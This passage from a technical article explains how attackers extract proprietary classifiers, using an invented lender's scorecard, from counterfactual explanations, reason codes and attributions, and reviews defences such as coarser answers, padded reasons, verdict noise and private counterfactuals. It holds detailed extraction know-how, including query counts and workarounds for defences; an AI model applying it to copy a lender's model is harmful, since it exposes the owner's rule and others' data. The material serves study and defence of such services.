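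(4, 8, 40) + 0.696 × (6, 3, 1) ≈ (8.17, 10.09, 40.70).

A subtracts her own values and gets 4.17, 2.09 and 0.70, which are in the ratio 6:3:1. Since the new point lies on the plane, she can put its values into 6 × years + 3 × months + unused credit to get the threshold, 120. She has found the whole boundary between decline and review with one query, compared with eight using gradients. To find the approval threshold, she needs one more counterfactual, from an applicant in review towards approval.

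Otto and colleagues prove that this works for any linear classifier if the distance is differentiable, meaning that surfaces of equal distance have no corners or edges. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, describes the result as recovering the full parameter vector from one query. As with verdicts, the attacker can recover the parameters only up to a common factor.

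The calculation works only if the answers are exact. If the lender's form accepts only whole numbers, the passing application nearest to A's is (8, 10, 42), which changes the three values by 4, 2 and 2. She would conclude that a percentage point of unused credit counts as much as a month, when it actually counts a third as much.

### The choice of distance

Now suppose the lender measures distance by adding up the absolute changes. A year in the job has the largest weight, so the nearest counterfactual changes only that feature, by 5.33 years. The growing ball is now an octahedron, and one of its corners touches the plane first. Planes at many angles could touch the same corner, so the point of contact no longer reveals the weights.

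| Distance | Nearest counterfactual for A | What it tells her |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (8.17, 10.09, 40.70) | The whole line between decline and review |
| Sum of absolute changes | (9.33, 8, 40) | One point on the line; a year counts at least as much as a month or a percentage point |
| Largest single change | (7.2, 11.2, 43.2) | One point on the line; higher values help on every feature |

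The second answer still implies a decline for 230 whole-number applications, including her own. If no closer input avoids a decline, the lender must decline everyone whose absolute differences from A total less than 5.33. Otto and colleagues add this kind of information to the test they use for plain verdicts. The test then becomes a slightly harder but still tractable optimisation problem.

A can get the weights by asking about two more applicants, and the three answers together give the whole line. If the missed payment was nine months ago instead of eight, the counterfactual has 8.83 years in the job instead of 9.33, so a month counts as much as half a year in the job. If 41 per cent of credit is unused instead of 40, the counterfactual has 9.17 years, so a percentage point counts as much as a sixth of a year.

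Otto and colleagues show that p + 1 counterfactuals are generally enough for a model with p features when the distance is not differentiable. Their attack uses its first query to find the direction in which the counterfactuals move, then picks p starting points whose counterfactuals are certain to determine the plane. It can need up to 2p − 1 queries if its first few starting points lie on the boundary.

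They recommend non-differentiable distances to lenders who want to protect a linear model. For a model with 30 features, using such a distance raises the number of queries needed to extract the model from one to 31. That might matter if each query is a real loan application, but it would hardly slow down a business customer with automated access.

To read the weights from a single counterfactual, the attacker also needs to know how the service scales the features. Suppose the lender uses Euclidean distance but divides each change by the feature's range (10 years, 24 months or 100 percentage points). A's nearest counterfactual is then about (5.02, 10.94, 57.04). If the attacker reads the changes as weights, she will think a percentage point counts about 17 times as much as a year. If she first divides each change by the square of the feature's range, she gets 6:3:1 again. If she doesn't know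 the scaling, she can ignore the direction and fit a plane through the counterfactuals of three well-chosen applicants.

### Robust counterfactuals

An applicant who follows a counterfactual exactly ends up on the boundary, where a small change for the worse can lead to another decline. A robust counterfactual is the nearest point that still passes after any change up to a fixed size, called the margin. With a margin of one unit of Euclidean distance, A's robust counterfactual is about (9.06, 10.53, 40.84), which scores 126.8.

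The margin does little to protect the rule. The change is still in the ratio 6:3:1, and if A knows the size of the margin, she can subtract it and recover the threshold. Otto and colleagues conclude that robust counterfactuals double the number of queries, because the attacker must also ask for the verdict on each starting point to know in which direction to subtract. But they count a verdict and a counterfactual as separate queries. A decline letter contains both, so robust counterfactuals would not double the number of queries against a lender that writes such letters.

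Their proofs assume a known margin. If A didn't know the margin, she could still get the weights from the direction of the change, then find the threshold by bisecting between her own case and the counterfactual. With ten verdicts, she could locate it to within a hundredth of a unit.

### Training a surrogate on counterfactuals

Most of the published attacks don't assume a linear rule. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs use a much simpler method. The attacker submits a set of cases, collects a verdict and a counterfactual for each, and trains a surrogate on both the cases and the counterfactuals, using the counterfactuals as extra labelled examples. Each case is paired with a counterfactual that has the opposite verdict, so the training data are balanced even if the service turns nearly everyone down. The attacker chooses all the queries in advance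 and can send them in one batch.

The attack was tested on small neural networks, including one that predicts from the Adult census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. With 1,000 queries drawn from the same data source, the surrogate agreed with the target on 94 to 95 per cent of test cases. Agreement was still about 93 per cent when the attacker knew only how common each feature's values were and generated queries from those frequencies. It fell to 84 to 86 per cent when the attacker drew values at random from the permitted ranges. Knowing the target's architecture made little difference.

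For comparison, they trained a surrogate on 8,059 verdicts without counterfactuals, and it reached only 81 per cent. Oksuz and colleagues repeat this comparison in their survey, but the label-only surrogate appears to have failed, perhaps by giving everyone the same answer. It predicted people's actual incomes correctly 76 per cent of the time, which is also the share of people in the data who earn $50,000 or less. On a credit card dataset, its accuracy of 78 per cent matched the share of customers who did not default. The counterfactuals probably helped, but by less than the 13 points the comparison suggests.

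Oksuz and colleagues also mention an attack by Kuppa and Le-Khac on cybersecurity models, in which the attacker uses counterfactuals to extend their data to more classes before training the copy.

### The boundary shift and DualCF

Treating counterfactuals as ordinary examples puts the surrogate's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose an attacker changes only A's unused credit and has two training examples, a decline at 40 per cent and a review at 72. Many training methods would place the boundary about halfway between them, at 56 per cent. The surrogate would then wrongly send everyone from 56 to 71 per cent to review.

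Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) call this error the decision boundary shift. It arises because the counterfactual lies close to the boundary, while the case the attacker started from may be far away. More queries reduce the error, but *DualCF* proposes asking for the counterfactual of the counterfactual instead. The application with 72 per cent unused goes to review, and the nearest one with a different verdict has 71 per cent. A surrogate trained on these two applications puts the boundary at 71.5 per cent.

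For a linear model, Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair gives an exact copy, even if the service always overshoots the boundary. Suppose the lender aims five points past the threshold in either direction. With Euclidean distance, A's counterfactual is then about (8.83, 10.41, 40.80), with a score of 125, and the counterfactual of that point is (7.52, 9.76, 40.59), with a score of 115. Their difference gives the ratio 6:3:1. Their midpoint, (8.17, 10.09, 40.70), is on the plane only because the overshoot is the same in both directions.

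DualCF was tested on neural networks trained on two artificial datasets and three real ones, two of which concerned credit. With few queries, its surrogates agreed with the target more often than surrogates trained on verdicts alone or by the method of Aïvodji and colleagues, and its results varied less from run to run. The differences shrank with more queries, because enough verdicts can train a good surrogate without explanations. On the real data, when queries were few, counterfactuals chosen by Euclidean distance helped the attacker more than those chosen by the sum of absolute changes. This fits the theory for linear models, although these targets were not linear.

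DualCF makes two requests for every starting case and needs the service to explain favourable verdicts too. A lender has little reason to tell a successful applicant how to get declined. If the invented lender explained only how to do better, an applicant in review would still learn what it takes to be approved, but the attacker would never get the case at 71 per cent.

### When the service explains only declines

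Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, correct the boundary shift without the second request, using a method they call counterfactual clamping. Their surrogate outputs a probability of acceptance, and a counterfactual adds to the training error only if the surrogate gives it a probability below a chosen level, usually 0.5. In the example with A's unused credit, the decline at 40 per cent pushes the surrogate's boundary upwards, and the counterfactual at 72 stops it from going any further.

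The table compares clamping with ordinary training on the same 400 queries. The service explains only unfavourable verdicts, and the attacker knows the target network's architecture. HELOC is a dataset of home-equity credit applications.

| Dataset | Test data: ordinary training | Test data: clamping | Uniform inputs: ordinary training | Uniform inputs: clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
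| COMPAS (reoffending) | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit card default | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| HELOC | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

Both attackers have the same counterfactuals, so the gain comes entirely from using them better. The results don't show how much the counterfactuals themselves leak.

One-sided explanations are a weak defence for a linear rule. Dissanayake and Dutta show that an attacker who submits random inputs succeeds as soon as one of them receives a counterfactual. The invented lender declines about 53 per cent of whole-number applications, so five random applications would include at least one decline about 98 per cent of the time.

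### How quickly the error falls on a curved boundary

When the boundary is curved, one counterfactual gives the boundary's slope at one point rather than the whole rule. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the line from an input to its nearest Euclidean counterfactual is perpendicular to any smooth boundary, so the attacker can draw the flat surface tangent to the boundary at that counterfactual. If the accepted region is convex, with no dents or holes, it lies on one side of every such surface. The surfaces then enclose it in a polytope, a solid with flat faces, which fits more closely as the attacker adds faces.

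Their theorem gives the expected share of uniformly drawn inputs on which the polytope and the target disagree. For n random counterfactual queries and d features, this error is of order

n^(−2/(d − 1))

as n becomes large. With three features the error falls in proportion to 1/n, so twice as many queries halve it. With 11 features, halving it takes 32 times as many queries, and with 30 features about 23,000 times as many. In tests on spherical boundaries, the error fell faster than this.

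The theorem assumes exact nearest counterfactuals, a convex accepted region and a boundary with a continuous second derivative. The last condition rules out decision trees, and few real classifiers are likely to meet all three. For a flat boundary the result is far too pessimistic, because the first touching surface is the boundary itself.

A second theorem drops convexity and covers ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces. One counterfactual on a piece is enough to recover it. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each. If it passes through k cells, and a random query has a chance of at least v of getting a counterfactual in any particular one of them, then n queries recover the boundary with probability at least

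1 − k(1 − v)^n.

With seven cells and v = 0.05, for example, 100 queries succeed at least 96 per cent of the time. A more convoluted boundary means a larger k and a smaller v. The theorem gives no way to calculate either for a real network, so an attacker can't use it to work out how many queries to plan for.

### Reconstructing a decision tree

The Tree Reconstruction Attack by Khouna and colleagues targets models whose boundaries run parallel to the feature axes, such as decision trees and random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. The attacker keeps a list of boxes to explore, starting with the whole input space. For each box, the attacker submits the case at its centre and asks for the nearest case inside the box with a different verdict. If there is one, the attacker splits the box at every feature that changed and adds the pieces to the list. If there is none, the whole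 box has a single verdict and is finished.

Suppose the lender uses only two features, the number of months since the applicant last missed a payment and the percentage of their credit that is unused. It declines anyone with less than 30 per cent unused. It reviews anyone else who missed a payment less than 15 months ago and approves the rest. It measures each change as a share of the feature's range. Each case below lists months first and unused credit second.

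| Query | Box | Case at the centre | Nearest different verdict in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | (12, 50): review | (15, 50): approve |
| 2 | 0 to 14 months | (7, 50): review | (7, 29): decline |
| 3 | 15 to 24 months | (19, 50): approve | (19, 29): decline |
| 4 to 7 | The four remaining boxes | One verdict each | None |

The attack finds the split at 15 months first because crossing it takes a change of three months, an eighth of the range, while getting down to 29 per cent takes a change of 21 points, about a fifth of its range. It has to find the split at 30 per cent twice, once on each side of the 15-month split. The copy is correct everywhere after three queries, and the attack uses the last four to prove this. The copy has four end points instead of the lender's three, but it makes the same decisions.

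Someone who already knew the tree could have proved it correct with five queries by starting closer to the 30 per cent line. Khouna and colleagues judge the attack by this kind of comparison, called competitive analysis. The competitive ratio is the number of queries the attack needs divided by the number an attacker with full knowledge would need, in the worst case. Here it is 7/5.

If feature i has sᵢ different split values and there are n in total, the worst case for the attack is

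2 × (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_m + 1) − 1 queries,

and the attacker with full knowledge needs 2n + 1. Twenty split values, ten on each of two features, could take 241 queries instead of 41. Twenty split values spread over ten features could take 118,097. The worst case thus grows on the order of (n/p)^p when the tree uses p features. Khouna and colleagues also prove that no attack that works by dividing the space in this way can have a better ratio, whichever point it submits in each box.

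In experiments the attack needed far fewer queries than the worst case. On random forests trained on the COMPAS data, with 5 to 100 trees and up to about 9,150 nodes, it produced exact copies with an average of 74 to 148 queries. Ten times as many nodes required only about 2.4 times as many queries, because the trees in a large forest are largely redundant. Khouna and colleagues also ran DualCF and the method of Aïvodji and colleagues with 3,000 queries each, and both reached 98 to 100 per cent agreement with no proof of equivalence. The number of queries was fixed, so those attacks may have come close with fewer. COMPAS is also an easy case because it has only five features, three of them yes-or-no.

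On single decision trees, the attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. The advantage was smaller for large trees on the datasets with the most features.

### What the tree attack needs from the service

These results depend on a service that finds the exact nearest counterfactual inside a box the attacker chooses. The service must also report reliably when the box contains none, which tells the attacker that every input in the box gets the same decision. Khouna and colleagues used OCEAN, a program that reads the complete model and solves an optimisation problem for every request. Deployed services rarely offer anything like this search. A lender that explains declines would choose its own search area, and it wouldn't confirm that every applicant in some region gets the same answer.

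Limiting the search to a box matters even in the small example. If the service always searched everywhere, the nearest different verdict to (19, 50) would be at (14, 50), across the split that the attacker has already found. The attacker could instead submit (24, 50), which is far enough from that split for the service to return (24, 29). Choosing queries this way might recover other trees too, but the limits on the number of queries would no longer apply, and proving that a box is finished would take many answers.

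DiCE, a widely used counterfactual tool, comes closer to what the attack needs. It lets its caller set a permitted range for each feature, so a service that passed this option on to customers would provide the box. But DiCE searches heuristically, so a counterfactual may still exist even if DiCE doesn't find one.

### Approximate, diverse and feasible counterfactuals

Inexact counterfactuals undermine attacks that depend on exactness, but they can help other attacks. Khouna and colleagues ran the two surrogate-training attacks with approximate counterfactuals from DiCE and exact ones from OCEAN, and the approximate ones produced better copies in most experiments. They attribute this to variety, since the approximate points don't all lie right next to the boundary. Even a poor counterfactual gives the attacker a second starting point for bisection.

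Many tools return several counterfactuals so that people can choose the change that suits them. Suppose the lender tells A that she could reach review with ten years in her job, 19 months since the missed payment or 72 per cent of her credit unused. If each is the smallest whole-number change to that feature, this one letter contains everything she learned from 17 label-only queries. If fractions were allowed, the letter would give her the exact weights. Aïvodji and colleagues found that surrogates also improved as the number of counterfactuals per query rose to three, five and seven. A limit on queries doesn't reduce this gain, because the extra counterfactuals arrive in the same reply.

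A lender might also suggest only feasible changes and, for example, never tell an applicant to spend longer in a job. A's nearest Euclidean counterfactual is then (4, 17.6, 43.2), from which the attacker can work out that a month counts three times as much as a percentage point, but not how much a year counts. For an applicant with five years in the job who is otherwise like A, the counterfactual is (5, 15.8, 42.6). If a month is worth three points and a percentage point is worth one, months and unused credit contribute 96 points in the first case and 90 in the second, so the extra year is worth six. On a linear rule, the attacker needs about one more query for each feature that the lender refuses to change, as long as the attacker can still vary that feature between applications.

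Dissanayake and Dutta tested several kinds of counterfactual on a neural network trained on the HELOC data. The table gives fidelity after 200 queries.

| Type of counterfactual | Ordinary training, test data | Clamping, test data | Clamping, uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, Euclidean | 93% | 96% | 95% |
| Nearest, sum of absolute changes | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Feasible, with some features fixed | 95% | 95% | 94% |
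| Nearest accepted real record | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Robust | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| Realistic, generated by an autoencoder | 78% | 82% | 78% |

Only the last type made a large difference. An autoencoder is a network that learns what typical data look like, and here it kept the counterfactuals similar to real accepted applicants. Many of them were well inside the accepted region, which reduced the accuracy of an attack that relies on points near the boundary. With clamping, increasing the number of queries from 100 to 200 even lowered fidelity on uniform inputs from 89 to 78 per cent. An attacker who noticed this could bisect towards the boundary instead, but Dissanayake and Dutta did not test this.

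Drawing counterfactuals from real records exposes other customers' data. If the lender answers A with the nearest earlier applicant who avoided a decline, she might receive applicant B's values, (7, 16, 35), which reveal B's job history, missed payment and use of credit. B scores 125, so the point is not on the boundary and its direction from A reveals no weights. Even so, the real-record row in the table shows that such answers can train a surrogate about as well as exact nearest counterfactuals.

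## Changing what the service returns

A lender can make its answers vaguer, narrower or noisier. Attackers read the same letter as honest applicants, so each of these changes also makes the letter less useful to honest applicants. Most of the changes still leave some attack possible.

### Coarser answers

The simplest changes drop detail from the reply. The table applies five of them to the invented lender.

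| Change | What it hides | What still works | What applicant A loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report review and decline as one verdict | The threshold at 120 | Bisection along the approval line | Any sign of how close she came |
| Round the score to the nearest ten | The exact score | Wide comparisons, and searching for the point where the rounded score jumps | Very little |
| List the reason codes alphabetically | Which loss is larger | Watching a code leave the list | Her most important reason |
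| Put two features under one code | Which feature caused the loss | Setting one of the two to its best value | What she could change |
| Withhold LIME's bin edges | Where the ranges end | Estimating the edges from similar data, as in *Cutpurse* | The ranges, which say little about the rule |

Merging the tiers hides a threshold but not the weights. An applicant with ten years in the job, 24 months since a missed payment and 60 per cent of credit unused scores 192, 32 points above the approval line, and A is 32 points below the review line. Lowering this applicant's features one at a time therefore gives the same distances A found by raising hers: 5.33 years, 10.67 months and 32 percentage points.

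Rounding turns the score into 24 narrow tiers. Suppose A files two applications that match her own except that one has no years in the job and the other has ten. They score 64 and 124, which the lender reports as 60 and 120. The difference suggests six points a year, but each rounded score can be off by five, so the true weight lies between five and seven. She can be more precise by finding where the reported score jumps from 90 to 100. With no years in the job, this happens when 71 per cent of her credit is unused, and with ten years, when 11 per cent is. Ten years in the job are therefore worth as much as 60 percentage points of unused credit, give or take one.

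Tramèr and colleagues suggested rounding confidence values as a defence, and this spoils attacks that solve equations from the exact values. Oksuz and colleagues point out that rounding has no effect on AUTOLYCUS, which uses only the verdict and the explanation.

Unordered reason codes remove one of A's two clues. In the earlier example, she could no longer see the swap at 52 per cent, but unused credit still dropped off the list after 64, and two such searches gave her all the ratios. Cutting the list to a single code hides the change after 64 per cent but shows the one after 52, when her top reason switches from unused credit to the missed payment.

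Alphabetical order works better against someone who only collects other people's letters. A reader could work out from A's ordered letter that a month is worth at most 3.75 percentage points. The unordered letter gives no limit on that ratio, although it still shows that a year is worth at most ten percentage points. Nobody seems to have measured how much either change slows an attacker on a real credit model.

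The lender also has to coarsen everything that carries the same information. Rounding the score achieves nothing if the reply includes exact Shapley values. A survey by Oksuz and colleagues describes a test of this problem in a different kind of attack, where the attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. A defence called MemGuard altered the confidence scores but left the explanations alone. Attacks that used the explanations still scored between 0.872 and 0.885, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

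### Faithful Defense: hiding a rule by adding to it

Zhong, Chen and Rudin propose Faithful Defense, a method for giving reasons that are true but cover few people. It is for the rule sets described earlier. They call an explanation faithful if it contains all the conditions of a rule that the applicant meets. It may also contain other conditions that are true of the applicant.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a lender denies everyone with an income below $5,000. The lender may tell a 20-year-old that it denied the application because the applicant's income is below $5,000 and their age is at most 20. This statement is true of everyone it covers but doesn't reveal that older people with the same income are denied too. The lender could have split its rule in two, one for people up to 20 and one for people over 20, without changing any decision. Zhong and colleagues argue that the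 longer explanation is one of the rules in that equivalent model.

The explanation also doesn't have to be complete. If someone meets two rules, the service needs to tell them about only one, with a note that there may be other reasons.

The lender wants to add the conditions that leave the fewest people covered. If e is the explanation, the problem is to

minimise the number of past cases that meet every condition in e,

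while adding no more than l conditions to the original rule. Without the limit on length, the lender could list everything it knows about the applicant, and the explanation would cover almost nobody else.

Every added condition excludes the past cases that fail it, so minimising the number covered means maximising the number excluded. This is the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a fixed number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. It is NP-hard, but a greedy method, which always adds the condition that excludes the most remaining cases, is guaranteed to exclude at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible number, or about 63 per cent. (Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718.)

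The four-rule lender from the section on reason codes can show the difference. Its rule 1 declines anyone who missed a payment less than 12 months ago and has less than 60 per cent of credit unused. Suppose 100 past applicants meet this rule, and the lender may add two of these conditions, all true of A:

- less than five years in the job, which excludes 40 of the 100;
- missed payment at least six months ago, which excludes 35;
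- at least 30 per cent of credit unused, which excludes 30.

The greedy method picks the job condition first. Suppose that adding the credit condition would then exclude another 12 people, and adding the missed-payment condition another ten. The method adds the credit condition, which leaves 52 people excluded and 48 covered. But if only five people fail both the missed-payment and credit conditions, that pair excludes 60 and leaves 40 covered. An integer program, which searches over all combinations of yes-or-no choices, would find this better pair.

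Zhong and colleagues test the greedy method and two versions of the integer program. The greedy method and one version of the integer program fill any unused places with random true conditions. If an earlier explanation already fits an applicant, the lender sends it again instead of producing a new one. Without this reuse, two people in the same region could receive different random conditions, and comparing their letters would show which conditions both contain.

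### How well the added conditions protect the rule

Zhong and colleagues tested the defence in the experiments described earlier, on 10,459 FICO cases, 1,000 German Credit cases and the small loan dataset. The three attackers knew how common each feature's values were but not how the features varied together. One chose queries at random, one used active learning and one moved features just past the stated limits. The researchers compared six explanation methods: the complete rule, the rule with random additions, the three versions of Faithful Defense, and LIME. They also ran the attacks without any explanation. They used LIME only with the attacker that moved features past the stated limits.

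With up to three added conditions, all three versions of Faithful Defense covered fewer denied test cases than complete rules or random additions did, on every dataset and against every attacker. Allowing five or seven additions reduced coverage further. The surrogates were usually less accurate too, and on the FICO and German data this held whether the attacker trained a decision tree, a random forest or boosted trees.

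For about the first 1,000 queries of the attack, Faithful Defense protected the model at least as well as LIME, but after that it was sometimes slightly worse. The attacker can safely add Faithful Defense's statements to the surrogate because they are true, but can't do the same with LIME's, which are sometimes false.

The method needs little computing time. The greedy version usually took less than a tenth of a second. The integer programs took longer, with a limit of three minutes, but were faster than LIME in most cases. Using a rule set in the first place lowered accuracy only slightly. On the FICO data, the rule set was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 and 73.0 per cent for two more complex models.

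An attacker who knows about the defence might do better than the three in these experiments, which counted how often each feature appeared and did not look for conditions that several explanations shared. Suppose the four-rule lender adds only "less than five years in the job" to A's explanation, which then covers 3,600 of the 7,920 whole-number applications under rule 1. If A changes her four years to five, the explanation no longer covers her, but the lender declines her again and has to send a new one. If the lender adds "at least five years in the job" this time, the conditions that the two explanations share are exactly those of rule 1, and together the explanations cover all 7,920 applications. With 23 features and three additions per explanation, the attacker would need more explanations and might confuse one rule with another.

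### Is a padded reason still honest?

A's padded letter is accurate in that the lender declines everyone who fits the description. But a person who receives a list of reasons will probably assume that each of them mattered. A might wrongly conclude that a longer job history would help, when the lender would still decline her with ten years in her job if nothing else changed.

The argument about splitting the rule doesn't remove this problem, because it would justify almost any addition. The lender could split rule 1 into one rule for people whose surnames begin with A to M and another for everyone else. No decision would change, but "your surname begins with C" could then appear in an explanation that is faithful by the definition above. The definition guarantees that the stated conditions are enough for a denial, but not that they are all needed, which A has to know if she wants to change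 the outcome.

Zhong and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what their explanations should do for applicants. The benefits they list include helping applicants improve their situation, check the data, appeal and take legal action. But in an appendix they write that the method isn't meant to tell people how to get a different decision, partly because that would reveal which features the model uses, information the method deliberately hides.

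A padded explanation is still useful for checking data. If the letter lists a missed payment that A in fact made, she can dispute it, and checking her job history as well takes little effort. It is less useful for an appeal, because she might focus on a fact that made no difference. The lender could reduce the harm by adding only tighter limits on features that the rule already uses, such as "between six and 11 months ago" for the missed payment. She would then know which features counted, but not how much they needed to change. The lender would also have fewer conditions to choose from, and so less protection.

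### Noise on attributions

The lender might instead keep the explanation's usual form and add random noise. Suppose it adds noise with a standard deviation of two points to each Shapley value. A's true values are −6 for her job, −9 for the missed payment and −8 for unused credit. The last two are so close that the noise would reverse their order more than a third of the time.

This noise hinders an attacker much less. The attacker submits one application with every feature at its minimum and another with every feature at its maximum. The true differences between their Shapley values are 60, 72 and 100 points, and the error in each difference has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Dividing the differences by the feature ranges of 10 years, 24 months and 100 percentage points gives the weights, with typical errors of about 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03. The lender would need far more noise to hide the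 weights, and much less than that would make the explanations useless to applicants.

Oksuz and colleagues found that noise could help the AUTOLYCUS attack. They added it to the bin edges that LIME returned for models of the crop dataset, either drawing new noise for each query or drawing it once and reusing it. Fixed noise improved the surrogates very slightly. New noise improved them more, because it led the attack to a more varied set of cases. More noise could have stopped the attack, but it damaged the explanations more than the extraction and produced impossible ranges. These results fit the later finding in *Cutpurse* that attackers don't need the service's exact edges.

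Oksuz and colleagues argue that adding noise to SHAP values would change which features AUTOLYCUS explores first, but that this would even out over many queries. *Cutpurse* found that the feature ranking made no overall difference anyway, so disturbing it should offer little protection.

Noise designed to mislead a model has not worked much better. Oksuz and colleagues give an example in their survey. Yan and colleagues tested such noise against their own attack, DMEAE, which trains a surrogate to copy image explanations. They shifted the explanations slightly in a direction chosen to cause errors. The attack's accuracy changed by only 0.49 percentage points on photographed house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10, so an explanation can look different to a person and still contain most of what a surrogate needs.

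### Random verdicts near the boundary

The service can also add noise to the verdict itself. This idea comes from randomised response, a survey method that *Sampling Attacks* (2020) describes as one of the oldest ways of protecting privacy. People answering a sensitive yes-or-no question sometimes give a random answer, so nobody can be sure of any individual's true answer, but the totals can still be estimated accurately.

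A defence called the boundary differentially private layer, or BDPL, applies this to classifiers. It gives the true verdict on inputs far from the decision boundary and flips some of the verdicts on inputs close to it. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, give the probability of a flip as

1/2 − √(e^(2t) − 1) / (2 + 2e^t),

where t sets the amount of noise. At t = 0 the verdict is a coin toss, and a larger t means fewer flips. The tests of BDPL used t = 0.01, for which this formula gives about 0.465, although Xian and colleagues state 0.48.

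If the lender did this to everyone who scores from 110 to 129, it would affect 5,008 of the 27,775 possible applications, or 18 per cent, and nearly half of those would get the wrong verdict. If A had 75 per cent of her credit unused, she would score 123 and qualify for a review, but the lender would decline her almost half the time. The method would make getting a loan partly a matter of chance, though it may be tolerable in a service that labels photographs.

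Honest users can lose as much accuracy as the attacker. Xian and colleagues consider a zone that contains a share 2ε of all queries, where the service decides each verdict by a fair coin toss. Honest users then get a wrong answer on a share ε of their queries. If the attacker cannot tell the true rule from one that gives the opposite verdicts inside the zone and the same verdicts outside it, choosing between the two at random also gives an average error of ε. With a zone of 20 per cent, both honest users and the attacker would be wrong 10 per cent of the time on average.

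They compare this result with published tests of BDPL on logistic regression and neural networks, using the mushroom and Adult Income data. With 1,000 queries, about 90 per cent of the service's answers were correct, and the attacker's copy agreed with the target about 62 per cent of the time. As the number of queries rose to 20,000, both figures moved towards 80 per cent. The defence slowed the attacker, but much of the early gap arose because the attacker had too little data.

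The theoretical protection is even weaker for the invented scorecard. The alternative rule would have to send scores from 110 to 119 to review, decline scores from 120 to 129, and otherwise agree with the lender. No weighted sum with a single threshold does that, so an attacker who knows that the rule is linear can rule it out and look for the edges of the random zone. For A, applications are always declined with up to 61 per cent unused credit and always reviewed from 82 per cent. If the zone extends equally far on both sides, the boundary is at the midpoint, 71.5 per cent. The edges are also parallel to the boundary, so they give the same weights.

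### Averaging over repeated queries

If the lender draws a new random number every time, the attacker can submit the same application repeatedly and take the most common answer. With a flip rate of 0.25, the majority of nine answers is right about 95 per cent of the time. To be right as often, the attacker would need about 540 answers at BDPL's rate of 0.465, and about 1,700 at 0.48. The attacker would need that many for each application inside the random zone, but only the last few steps of a bisection fall there.

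Differential privacy measures this loss of protection. It limits how much the probability of any output can change when the protected information changes. With a flip rate of one in four, any answer is at most three times as likely under one true verdict as under the other, which corresponds to the privacy parameter of ln 3 in *Sampling Attacks*. Nine independent answers can raise that ratio to 3^9, or 19,683. A guarantee for one answer therefore helps little unless the lender also limits how many independent answers it gives.

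The lender can prevent this attack by always returning the same answer for the same application values. It might do this by calculating the flip from those values and a secret key. An attacker who submits the same application 540 times then gets the same answer each time and learns nothing new from averaging. The flip must not depend on which account submits the application, or an attacker could average the answers from several accounts.

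Fixed answers don't stop an attacker from averaging over different applications. On the scorecard, 253 whole-number applications score exactly 120, and the service decides separately whether to flip the verdict on each. An attacker who fits one line to many verdicts near the boundary averages out the flips without repeating a query. Xian and colleagues prove that if every flip rate is below one half, an attacker who fits a model of the right kind to enough answers recovers the rule exactly. If every rate were above one half, the attacker would recover its exact opposite.

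The lender could make this kind of averaging harder by giving groups of similar applications the same flip. But if the groups are large, the lender has in effect adopted a different rule. The attacker copies that rule, and its mistakes affect applicants.

*Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes keeping verdicts stable for similar inputs instead of flipping them at random. The service adds noise to copies of the input and returns the most common verdict. This hides fine details of how the output depends on the input, but it wouldn't hide a linear boundary. If the noise is equally likely in opposite directions, most noisy copies of an application fall on the same side of a linear boundary as the original, so the service returns the verdict the lender would have given without the noise.

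### Private counterfactuals

A lender can add noise only while training the program that writes the explanations. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this on a neural network that generates counterfactuals. They limited how strongly any one training example could influence the generator and added noise to its updates. The finished generator doesn't draw new privacy noise for each answer, so an attacker can't average the noise away by repeating a query.

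The attacker sent up to 1,000 random inputs and trained a surrogate to match both the target's probabilities and its decisions. The tests covered financial distress among loan applicants, credit card fraud and California house prices. The table gives the range of agreement between the surrogate and the target as the number of queries increased.

| Dataset | No counterfactuals | Private counterfactuals |
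|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants | 57–79% | 60–83% |
| Card fraud | 60–81% | 63–82% |
| House prices | 59–75% | 59–68% |

Ordinary counterfactuals helped the attacker much more than private ones. With 50 to 200 queries on the loan data, agreement was 83 to 87 per cent with ordinary counterfactuals and 60 to 75 per cent with private ones. On the fraud data, agreement reached 90 per cent with 100 queries and ordinary counterfactuals. Private training therefore removed most of the extra leakage from counterfactuals, and on the housing data the attacker appears to have done worse with private counterfactuals than with none.

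The private counterfactuals were also worse as explanations on two of the three datasets. Ezzeddine and colleagues measured how much a counterfactual raised the probability of the desired outcome. The average increase fell from 0.243 to 0.121 on the loan data and from 0.700 to 0.445 on the fraud data, but rose slightly on the housing data, from 0.633 to 0.678. The private counterfactuals changed the inputs less on all three datasets, but a smaller change helps the user only if it still changes the verdict. If the lender told A that 60 per cent unused credit would get her a review, she could reach that figure and still be declined, with 108 points. An attacker could discover the error with one query.

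The private counterfactuals probably protected the model because, unlike ordinary ones, they didn't make the attacker's random inputs more realistic. More realistic inputs made better training data for the surrogate. On the loan data, a measure of how unlike real cases the inputs were fell from 15.6 for the random inputs to 8.6 for the ordinary counterfactuals, but was 15.7 for the private ones. An attacker who already has realistic applications might not need this help, and the experiment doesn't show how well the protection would work against such an attacker. The measurements of quality also used random inputs, so they don't show how good the advice would be for a real applicant.

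### What private training protects

The lender could also train the classifier with differential privacy. The common method, DP-SGD, limits the influence of each training example and adds noise at every step, as *Robust Privacy* explains. Training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without any one person's record, so it is hard to tell from the model whether applicant B was in the training data.

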